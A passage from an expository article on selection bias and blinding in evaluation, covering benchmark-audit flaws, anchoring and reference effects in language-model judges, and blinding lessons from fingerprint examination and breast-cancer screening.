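Reviewing only the disagreements is a bigger problem for recall, the share of all errors that the system finds. GPT-5's recall was 71% against the medical experts' reference. That reference leaves out any error that both the annotators and GPT-5 missed, so the true recall is probably lower.

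Cecil and Freedman also ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt. Against the medical experts' reference, its median precision was 82% and its median recall 67%. The model was unchanged, but nobody had adjudicated its new alarms. If one of them identified a real error that everyone had missed, it counted as a false alarm. Any new system scored against this reference has the same disadvantage when compared with the GPT-5 run that helped create it.

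Exposure probably contributed as well. In 65% of their initial judgments, the medical experts reported an error, and the total rose to 85% after they read comments from the annotators and GPT-5. The comments may have supplied missing facts, since the experts had said in 12% of judgments that they needed to do more research. But the scoring rule counted an error if the expert reported one at either stage, so the comments could only raise the total. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but incorrect comment could have influenced the experts.

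The clearest case of one-sided selection is the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes the problem's tests. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, where some tests might have accepted incorrect solutions.

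OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark instead of correcting them, so no inflated score resulted. It was also concerned that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Suppose, though, that a model had solved 400 of the 500 problems and none of the 82 or so flawed ones. Deleting the flawed problems would have raised its score from 80% to about 96%, even though nobody had checked most of the problems it passed.

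OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which looked for faults in both directions. An automated filter examined the tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. Engineers formed their own view of each flagged task before reading the automated analysis. For each of about 69 tasks (9.4% of the whole benchmark), the problem they identified most often was that the tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete solution. A review limited to the models' failures would tend to miss such faults. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so there may be more of these faults among the other 445.

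### Reviewing a sample of the agreements

Reviewing every item removes the selection effect. The Med-Gemini researchers did this by asking physicians to check the whole MedQA test. If that is too much work, a project can use an approach the FDA describes and apply the best available method to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. It then has to weight the sampled agreements to account for the ones nobody reviewed.

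In the worked case with 1,000 items, the model and the key agree on 740 and disagree on 260. Suppose the project reviews all 260 disagreements and finds the model right on 80. It also reviews 148 of the agreements, one in five, and finds 4 shared errors. Each of these stands for five, so the project estimates that there are 20 shared errors altogether. The model's estimated accuracy is

(740 − 20 + 80) / 1,000 = 80%

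Without the weighting, the model's estimated accuracy would be 55% (224 of the 408 reviewed items), because disagreements are heavily overrepresented in the reviewed set.

Another random sample might contain two shared errors, or seven. With a sample of 148 agreements, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, nearly as large as the bias the sample is meant to remove. Reviewing half of the agreements would reduce it to about 0.9 points. A very small sample can rule out only a high error rate. If Ye and colleagues had asked physicians to check 25 of the 601 confirmed answers and the physicians had found no mistakes, the true error rate among the 601 could still have been as high as 11%.

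The reviewers also have to be much more reliable than the original key. Of the 148 sampled agreements, 144 are correct. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would wrongly reject about 14 of those while looking for the 4 real errors, and the model's estimated accuracy would fall well below 80%. The FDA therefore requires the further test to be a reference standard, meaning the best available method. For a benchmark, that could be several experts who work on each item independently and must identify a specific mistake before rejecting an answer.

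Reviewers shouldn't know which items are agreements, since they might expect to find nothing wrong and check less carefully. Sampling agreements also doesn't change how reviewers handle disagreements. If they still accept a fifth of the model's errors among the disagreements, as the fourth reviewer did, the model will score 82.8% even when the sample accounts for every shared error.

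## Language models as evaluators

Language models did part of the checking in the audits by Ye and colleagues and by Cecil and Freedman, and some projects have a model do all the rating. A model in this role, usually called a judge, can also solve a problem before it grades somebody else's solution. But a person who has committed to an answer remembers working it out, whereas a language model only continues the text it receives (its context) and carries nothing over from one call to the next unless somebody includes it in the new context.

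### How a model can commit

Whoever writes the prompts decides what the judge sees at each step. There are several ways to obtain an initial answer, and they differ in what information they give the judge.

| Where the judge solves the problem | Is its solution answer-blind? | Is its solution in the context when it grades? |
|---|---|---|
| In the grading prompt, after the answer to be graded | No | Yes |
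| Earlier in the same conversation, before the answer to be graded arrives | Yes | Yes |
| In a separate call, after which the project pastes the solution into the grading prompt as a reference | Yes | Yes |
| In a separate call, after which the project stores the solution or score outside the model | Yes | No |

When a judge solves the problem in the grading prompt, the answer to be graded is already in the context and can affect every step of its solution. Writing the solution before the grade therefore doesn't guarantee an independent commitment. A solution written without the answer in context and then stored avoids this problem, but if the judge doesn't see it while grading, it can't influence the grade or help the judge spot an error. It mainly serves as a record that the project can compare with the grade afterwards.

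### Solving a problem before grading it

The best-known early test of having a model solve a problem before grading answers to it comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They noticed that the answers GPT-4 was grading sometimes misled it into misgrading elementary mathematics problems that it solved correctly when asked separately.

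They then had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders, for 20 judgments per prompt. They counted it as a failure when GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading. It failed 3 times when the researchers obtained GPT-4's solution in a separate call and inserted it as a reference.

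Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 solved a problem in the same prompt where it graded answers, it often made exactly the same mistake as those answers. This explains why solving the problem in a separate call might work better, although the difference between 6 failures in the shared prompt and 3 with a separate call could easily be chance. These counts also leave out correct answers that GPT-4 rejected, so they don't show whether having a reference made it too strict.

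These counts are for GPT-4, which is now an old model, but the weakness has persisted in later models, at least on harder material. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, a more recent study, gave judges an answer's reasoning along with its conclusion. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges could use the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but reasoning that only looked good misled them too.

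Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's judgments to some of their human voters after they had voted. They did this only when a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, and asked whether GPT-4's judgment was reasonable. People said it was in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It might, but the revised votes would have been a poor standard to measure GPT-4 against. In the main comparison, GPT-4 and the human voters agreed about 66% of the time. If people had changed 34% of the votes that disagreed with GPT-4 to match it, agreement would have risen to about 78%, whether or not GPT-4 was right.

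### When the reference is wrong

A judge that solves the problem separately may still get it wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' test set, and found that 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

To measure the damage, they corrected those references and added 160 finance questions with answers written by professionals. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when picking the correct response from a pair.

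| Agreement with experts (kappa) | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Solving the question first helped GPT-4o a little when its solution was right. When its solution was wrong, agreement seems to have fallen, though by barely more than the margin of error. Some of the other judges, when grading responses one at a time, did slightly better with their own wrong answer than with no answer. The evidence is clearer that solving first did not substantially improve any judge's grading on questions it couldn't answer, whereas a correct reference did. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so it would have committed to a wrong answer on almost a third of them.

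Krumdick and colleagues also planted errors in the human-written references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the faulty ones. The judges had mostly followed the faulty references and rejected correct responses. Once people had verified them, references written by GPT-4o did nearly as well (0.61) as the human-written ones, so checking the answer mattered most.

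Judges occasionally noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, which is welcome if the reference really is wrong. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges also depart from a supplied reference because of what they already know, and that the usual changes to the prompt don't stop them. A project that supplies a reference therefore can't assume that the judge graded against it.

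A correct reference can also do harm when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Giving the judges the original article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that pointed at real errors. Adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of that improvement. With the reference summary alone, the judges did no better than with neither document.

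Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. A likely reason for the difference is that two good summaries may include different facts, and the judge treats the mismatch as an error, much as freer human translations seemed to make human raters stricter. A judge's own summary, even a carefully written one, would presumably cause the same problem if used as the reference.

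References have nevertheless proved useful in training. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) tested self-improvement, in which a model learns from its own judgments. Models that judged with reference answers scored on average 5.3 points higher on one benchmark and 3.6 points higher on another than models that judged without them. But model judges also score those benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect what such judges tend to score highly.

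### Earlier scores in the judge's prompt

A judge's context may also contain numbers. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran a version of the wheel-of-fortune experiment on 11 models. A prompt might mention that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then ask how much a pelican weighs. Such irrelevant numbers clearly shifted GPT-4o's answers on 13% of questions and those of Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, on 5%. The shares rose to 37% and 33% when the model first had to say whether the true value was above or below a given number.

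These were general-knowledge questions, but an earlier score can easily reach a judge in practice. When a system asks a model to revise rejected work, for instance, the old score often stays in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect with 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

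- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guidelines.
- The prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- The prompt said that the text was a revision, numbered the attempt and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

The study repeated each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). That made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

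| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
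| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though two of them lowered their scores only slightly. Scores for code reviews fell by just 0.05 on average, while scores for the other kinds of text fell by about 0.3. The large number of calls doesn't make up for having only 20 texts, and the intervals reflect how much the effect varied from text to text.

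The judges weren't told that the earlier scores were random. As with the invented scores in the grant competition, a low score from a previous evaluation would normally be some evidence of poor work, so taking it into account wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Even so, people who want a fresh opinion don't get one from a judge that uses earlier scores.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the judges were weighing the earlier score as evidence, in which case a 1 should have lowered their scores more than a 3.9. They used GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing. Without an earlier score in the prompt, the chance that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 was 7%. With one, the chance was almost 100%, and the value of the earlier score made practically no difference. On one of the summaries, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

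The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the score itself, because the prompt also numbered the attempt and called the text a revision. It also doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one, since every score was below the pass mark.

The researchers tried two remedies on the same summary. Telling GPT-4.1 to analyse the text criterion by criterion before scoring increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63. This resembles asking a judge to solve the problem within the grading prompt, because the earlier score is already in the judge's context when it starts its analysis. When GPT-4.1 was told to disregard earlier scores, the drop no longer depended on the size of the earlier score, but it was still 0.46.

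They also tested labels, using 441 messages that an older model had classified as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. People had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 reclassified the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when its prompt left out the old label, and 11.3% when the prompt included it. A project that shows a model the existing answer key while having it recheck that key could therefore miss about half the corrections the model would otherwise make.

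For the other 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without the label switched to the false one. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was the same with or without the false label, so a remedy that fails for scores may still work for categories.

### When the model can see its own first answer

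In these tests the earlier judgment came from somebody else. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers examined what happens when a model can see its own first answer (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had made up the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.

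In one condition, "xx" replaced Gemma's first answer, so the conversation contained no record of its choice. This is impossible with people, who usually remember what they have just said. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if the first answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden. When the second prompt contained no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

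To test whether the model was simply copying the answer recorded for it in the conversation, the researchers gave it a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes recorded the wrong choice as its own. It rejected 74.5% of these false answers but only 8.8% of its real ones, so it was rechecking the question to some degree.

A visible first answer therefore acts as a commitment for a model. Whether that is good depends on how far the model should shift in response to advice. The reasoning behind Collins's pass-or-fail example implies that, if the two models' errors are independent, the first model should keep its answer when its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when its first answer was hidden.

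| Stated accuracy of the advice | Confidence needed to justify keeping the answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the model equivalent of the useless-advice experiments. The prompt gave the advice's accuracy as 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-way choice. Gemma still usually followed the advice unless its confidence in its own answer had been above 77%.

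When the model could see its first answer, its final confidence was closer to the ideal, slightly too high instead of much too low. Its bias toward its own answer partly offset its tendency to give too much weight to contradiction. The two biases may not offset each other in other settings. Kumaran and colleagues found the same bias toward a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, but all the models were answering questions rather than grading answers.

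Keeping a model judge's own solution in the context while it grades, rather than storing it out of view, involves a trade-off. The visible solution should make the judge less likely to be persuaded by a wrong answer. It may also make the judge reject correct answers that differ from its own, especially on questions where its own solution is wrong.

### Writing down the evidence before the verdict

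A judge could instead commit to its evidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open-weight models as judges of paired summaries. In most of the tests, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. They first showed the judge these labels swapped, then revealed the "true" ones and checked whether the verdict changed.

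Judges that gave an immediate verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Judges that worked through a list of criteria changed it in 76% to 82%. In a stricter procedure, judges had to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then base their scores on those notes alone, without editing them. These judges changed their verdict in 5% to 22% of cases.

The strict procedure also produced many more ties, which were the right result for equivalent summaries. The ties alone probably don't explain the improvement, because judges that only worked through the criteria also declared many ties when they saw no labels but revised their verdicts far more often when the labels changed.

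Some of the revisions may have had little to do with the labels. The judges that gave an immediate verdict had barely moved towards the summary that the misleading labels favoured, so it is odd that correcting those labels overturned most of their verdicts. They may have changed their answers partly because they were asked again. Asking some judges again without new labels would have settled this, but the experiment did not do so. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals.

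The judge had the labels in its context while writing the notes, so the notes were not blind. Locking them prevented the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a new label, but the old label could still have influenced which evidence it chose. The experiment also did not test earlier scores or wrong answers, which might influence the notes more than a label does.

A judge's final verdict may not follow the evidence it has listed. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict, which could be that the evidence was mixed. In most cases where a judge wrongly chose one side, it had already listed the evidence for the other. The proportion was lower for the two open-weight judges (27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37), perhaps because they had listed less of the opposing evidence.

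### What a fresh context can remove

People carry what they have learned from one item to the next, as the judges in the weight-estimation experiment did, and nobody can make them forget it. With a model, a project can start every item in a new context that contains no earlier items or scores. If the model instead grades a long list in one conversation, its earlier grades remain in the context. The prior-score study suggests that those grades could influence later ones, although it tested earlier scores for the same text, not for other items on a list.

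A fresh context also makes contamination easier to measure. The pathologists who judged tissue images with and without AI help had to wait two weeks between rounds, and might still have remembered some images. Kumaran and colleagues could put each question to Gemma in all 36 versions of their experiment without one version affecting another.

But a new context doesn't change what a model learned in training, which may include the test itself. Tapwal and colleagues assembled new documents because models had probably already read at least part of the well-known collections of news summaries. A model also keeps its opinions in a new context. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that rated how persuasive a text was, and traced 88% of the failures it analysed to ratings inflated by the judge's own beliefs. It found the same weakness in essay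 grading and debate judging.

The judge may also have been trained similarly to the model it grades, in which case their errors can be correlated even if the judge doesn't see the model's answers. Suppose the model and the judge each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge solves every question in a separate call, without seeing the model's answers. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will be wrong on about 4 of the model's 20 and can catch the other 16. If similar training makes them give the same wrong answers to 12 questions, the judge can catch only 8 of the model's errors, even though it is just as accurate overall.

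A judge's own answer most closely resembles the answer it is grading when a model grades itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The gap was particularly large when the judge used its own answer as the reference, presumably because the response and the reference contained the same mistake. A human-written reference narrowed the gap.

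Using a judge from another company may not be enough to get an independent judgment. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews, and systems built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the others. Criticisms by different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. The number of criticisms per review may explain part of the gap, because each AI reviewer could list at most five and the human reviewers averaged almost nine.

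The AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence (60% against 48%), and about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human had. But agreement among three AI reviewers provides less independent confirmation than agreement among three people, even if each model worked in a fresh context and never saw the others' reviews.

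## What forensic science and medicine show about blinding

The people running a project can hide an earlier answer from a language model by starting a new context. With human evaluators, they have to decide what to withhold, from whom, and when to reveal it. Forensic laboratories, breast screening programmes and clinical trials have had to make the same decisions for years.

| Field | Information withheld | From whom | Until when | Closest equivalent in evaluating a model |
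|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and DNA work | The suspect's sample | The examiner | The examiner has documented the crime-scene trace | Hiding the model's answer until the evaluator has recorded their own |
| Breast screening | The first reader's verdict | The second reader | The second reader has recorded a verdict | Hiding one rater's score from another |
| Clinical trials | The treatment each patient received | The person assessing the outcome | The assessor has recorded the outcome | Hiding which system wrote an answer |

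### Reading the trace before the suspect's sample

A latent print is a mark from an unknown person's finger, often smudged or incomplete. Examiners look in it for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and compare them with a clear print from a known person. When the latent is unclear, seeing the known print can influence which minutiae examiners find in it.

This happened after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when the FBI wrongly matched a latent print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) cites the official inquiry. After finding as many as ten points of unusual similarity, the examiners began to find further features that were in Mayfield's print but not in the latent. The first examiner also reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked.

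In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed a remedy for DNA work, where an analyst may have to decide whether a faint signal is real. Analysts would examine and document the trace before seeing any reference sample. They could then change their analysis as often as they liked, provided they documented each change.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the same order and also limits the changes. They suggest several possible limits:

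- Examiners may make only a certain number of changes, perhaps set as a proportion of the original analysis.
- Examiners may add features but not delete them.
- Examiners state their confidence in each judgment before they see the reference sample. They can then revise the uncertain ones, but a change to a confident one requires a blind review by another examiner, or the rules forbid it.

Dror and colleagues stopped short of banning changes altogether, because a reference sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight.

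In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the method to other kinds of expert judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* summarises the extended version, in which experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. In *Biased and Biasing*, for example, Dror suggests that a detective should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

Experts don't need to see irrelevant information at all. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people comparing a perpetrator's face with possible matches judged a face as more similar when a computer had supposedly given it a high match score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. Evaluators likewise don't need to see a model's past scores, but a project can only delay showing them the model's answer.

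### What fingerprint examiners changed

Ulery and colleagues measured how much examiners revise their records in practice. They gave 170 working examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software first showed only the latent print, and examiners marked its minutiae, rated the clarity of each area and judged whether the print was good enough to use. The known print then appeared, examiners could revise anything, and the software saved the records from before and after.

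Across 2,957 comparisons, the examiners left 87% of their original minutiae where they were, moved 6% and deleted 7%. They also added new minutiae equal to 17% of the original number. The changes depended heavily on whether the two prints came from the same finger, which the examiners didn't know.

| Prints and conclusion | Comparisons | Share with minutiae added or deleted | New minutiae, relative to the original number |
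|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, examiner declared a match | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Same finger, inconclusive | 554 | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger, examiner wrongly ruled it out | 130 | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers, inconclusive | 150 | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Different fingers, examiner ruled it out | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |

The table leaves out one comparison, the study's only false match. Even when examiners reached no conclusion, they added far more minutiae if the prints came from the same finger. A clear print of the same finger shows an examiner where to look, so many of the additions were probably real features that the examiner had missed. A second look at the latent alone might also have produced some changes, but it can't explain why examiners added so many more minutiae when the prints came from the same finger.

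Examiners also counted those additions as evidence for the match. In 140 cases, they declared a match on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae, and in 93 of those cases they had added at least one of the minutiae after seeing the known print. The added minutiae may have been genuine, but examiners didn't find them independently of the known print.

The false match was an extreme case of revision. The examiner marked 17 minutiae in the latent, then deleted 16, moved the other, added 13 new ones, and rated the comparison as easy. None of the ten other examiners who saw the same pair declared a match. Ulery and colleagues conclude, however, that such changes don't reliably predict errors. This examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, and other examiners sometimes made extensive changes before correctly declaring a match. The researchers suggest looking for examiners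 with unusually high rates of change, which a project could also do with its evaluators.

### Which changes to allow

A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and considered most of them reasonable. For example, an examiner might have noticed a detail at first but not thought it worth marking, or known that a ridge ended somewhere in a blurred area but not exactly where. The panel was more concerned about changes that made up for a careless first analysis, and about features that nobody could have detected in the latent print without seeing the known print.

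Evaluators can apply the same test to a change of mind. If a model's proof reveals a missing case in an evaluator's solution, another mathematician can confirm the gap without relying on the model. But if an evaluator rereads an ambiguous sentence and now finds the model's interpretation more natural, there may be nothing to check. In that case, a project could show the sentence to someone who hasn't seen the model's answer, similar to the blind review that Dror and colleagues suggest.

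Strict limits on revising a first judgment would discard useful information. Examiners initially judged some latent prints good enough to rule a person out but not to identify anyone. When they compared these latents with a print from the same finger, they declared a match 26% of the time. These 103 correct matches were about 6% of all correct matches in the study, and a rule that made the first judgment final would have prevented all of them. In nearly all of these cases, at least one other examiner reached the same conclusion.

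The study's data also show weaknesses in each proposed limit. An add-only rule would have stopped the 16 deletions in the false match but not the 13 additions, and it would have allowed the imaginary features in the Mayfield case. In correct matches, additions and deletions together averaged 29% of the original minutiae, so a 25% cap would have interfered with many correct matches.

A rule based on confidence seems more promising, because examiners did change more in areas they had rated unclear. But in 72% of their matches, they also changed minutiae in areas where they had said they were certain of every minutia. Sending all of these for blind review would take a lot of work. The typical clarity rating from several examiners predicted changes slightly better than the examiner's own rating, so a project might do better to ask several evaluators how certain an answer is.

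Keeping detailed records may affect the judgment too. In an earlier study by the same team, examiners didn't have to mark features, and they declared matches on 1.8% of the latents they had judged unfit for identification, compared with 26% in this study. The gap remained (3% against 24%) on 83 pairs of prints that both studies used. Ulery and colleagues suspect that marking each correspondence made examiners more willing to declare a match. If so, asking evaluators to list every point where their answer agrees with the model's could make them more favourable to the model's answer.

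None of this shows how much seeing the latent print first protects accuracy, because every examiner in the study saw it first. Few studies have tested the method directly. Stephens and Neal (2026), in *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, plan to have about 600 forensic evaluators use their toolkit on mock cases, but the study they describe would examine how evaluators use the toolkit, not whether it improves their conclusions.

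Another forensic method hides which sample belongs to the suspect by mixing it with samples from people known to be innocent. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence* reports an experiment in which the method substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects. It wasn't better overall, because its results were less useful for clearing people. An equivalent test for evaluators would mix planted wrong answers with the model's and count how many the evaluators accept.

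### Second readers in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The second reader may or may not see the first reader's decision. Unlike the fingerprint examiner, a blinded second reader never needs the hidden information to do the job.

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods in a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands. The programme alternated between them every month for two years, covering 87,487 screens. It always referred women for further tests when the readers disagreed.

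| Outcome | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women referred | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 83% | 76% |

In the last row, cancers that appeared within two years count as missed. The difference in that row was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found per 1,000 screens was not. Monthly alternation makes it unlikely that the two groups of women differed much, although it isn't the same as randomising each woman.

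The same team's *Discrepant screening mammography assessments* (2015) helps to explain the result. Only one of the two readers wanted a recall in 830 of 1,452 recalls with blinding and in 346 of 1,188 without it. Both readers wanted the other 622 recalls with blinding and 842 without, from similar numbers of screens. If the first readers behaved the same way in both periods, second readers who could see the first verdict seem to have joined about 220 recalls that they would otherwise have left to the first reader. Those women would have been recalled anyway. The second readers also seem to have held back about 260 recalls of their own.

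A second rater in an evaluation project may likewise keep quiet about a suspected flaw after seeing that a colleague passed the answer.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England, where another reader or a group settles disagreements. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time without blinding and 69.8% with it. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing the first reader's decision apparently influenced these second readers only when that decision was to recall.

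Blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls after arbitration in England (3.96% against 4.16%), but with more recalls in the Netherlands. A likely reason is that the programmes handle disagreement differently. In the Netherlands, one reader alone could trigger a referral, so independent readers produced more referrals. In England, a second reader who copied an unnecessary recall prevented the disagreement that would have sent the case to arbitration. In England, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% when the reader was not, while the share of cancers found was the same.

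The English comparison is less secure, because most centres used only one arrangement. First readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%), and seeing another reader's verdict can't explain that difference, because no one had read the images before them. Cooper and colleagues found similar effects on recall in the six centres that used both arrangements, but some of the difference in outcomes may come from other differences between the centres.

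The Dutch researchers also had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively. With this arbitration, blinded reading would have found 76.0% of cancers and recalled 2.2% of women. Sighted reading without arbitration had found the same share of cancers but recalled 2.8% of women. Blinded reading without arbitration had found 83.2% of cancers, so arbitration would have lost some of them. An adjudicator can discard a correct objection, so a project that blinds its raters also needs a reliable way to settle the extra disagreements.

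Some programmes, such as Scotland's, blind second readers at first but let them look at the first reader's verdict. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Agreement between pairs of readers was not associated with how many cancers they found, but the study had only 11 readers and didn't count cancers that appeared between screenings. The data also didn't record which second readers had looked at the first verdict. An evaluation project that lets raters unblind themselves should at least log when they do.

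### When the first reader is an AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether second readers treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They always saw the first reader's marks, which came at random from an AI or from one of five radiologists and appeared as identical boxes. Half the time, also at random, the researchers blinded the second readers to the source of the marks.

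After accounting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague (odds ratio 2.14). Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers rejecting more of the AI's false alarms. The probability of a correct decision rises by less than the odds do. If a second reader had a 40% chance of correcting a colleague's mistake, an odds ratio of 2.14 would give them a 59% chance of correcting the same mistake by the AI.

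This is encouraging for anyone worried about automation bias, but there are reasons for caution:

- The final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), mostly because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.
- The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. The statistical model accounts for whether the first opinion was wrong, not for how obviously wrong it was.
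- Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had. That is enough to explain why they found fewer of the cancers when the AI went first (85.2% against 90.7%).

The second readers were more suspicious of the AI, but across both kinds of first reader they still left 201 of 394 false alarms and 32 of 52 missed cancers uncorrected.

The study used one centre and one AI setting, and one of its authors works for the company that makes the AI. It included far more cancers than ordinary screening would, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. Other radiologists have been less resistant. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* that readers with AI support missed 39 cancers they had previously detected and newly detected only 16.

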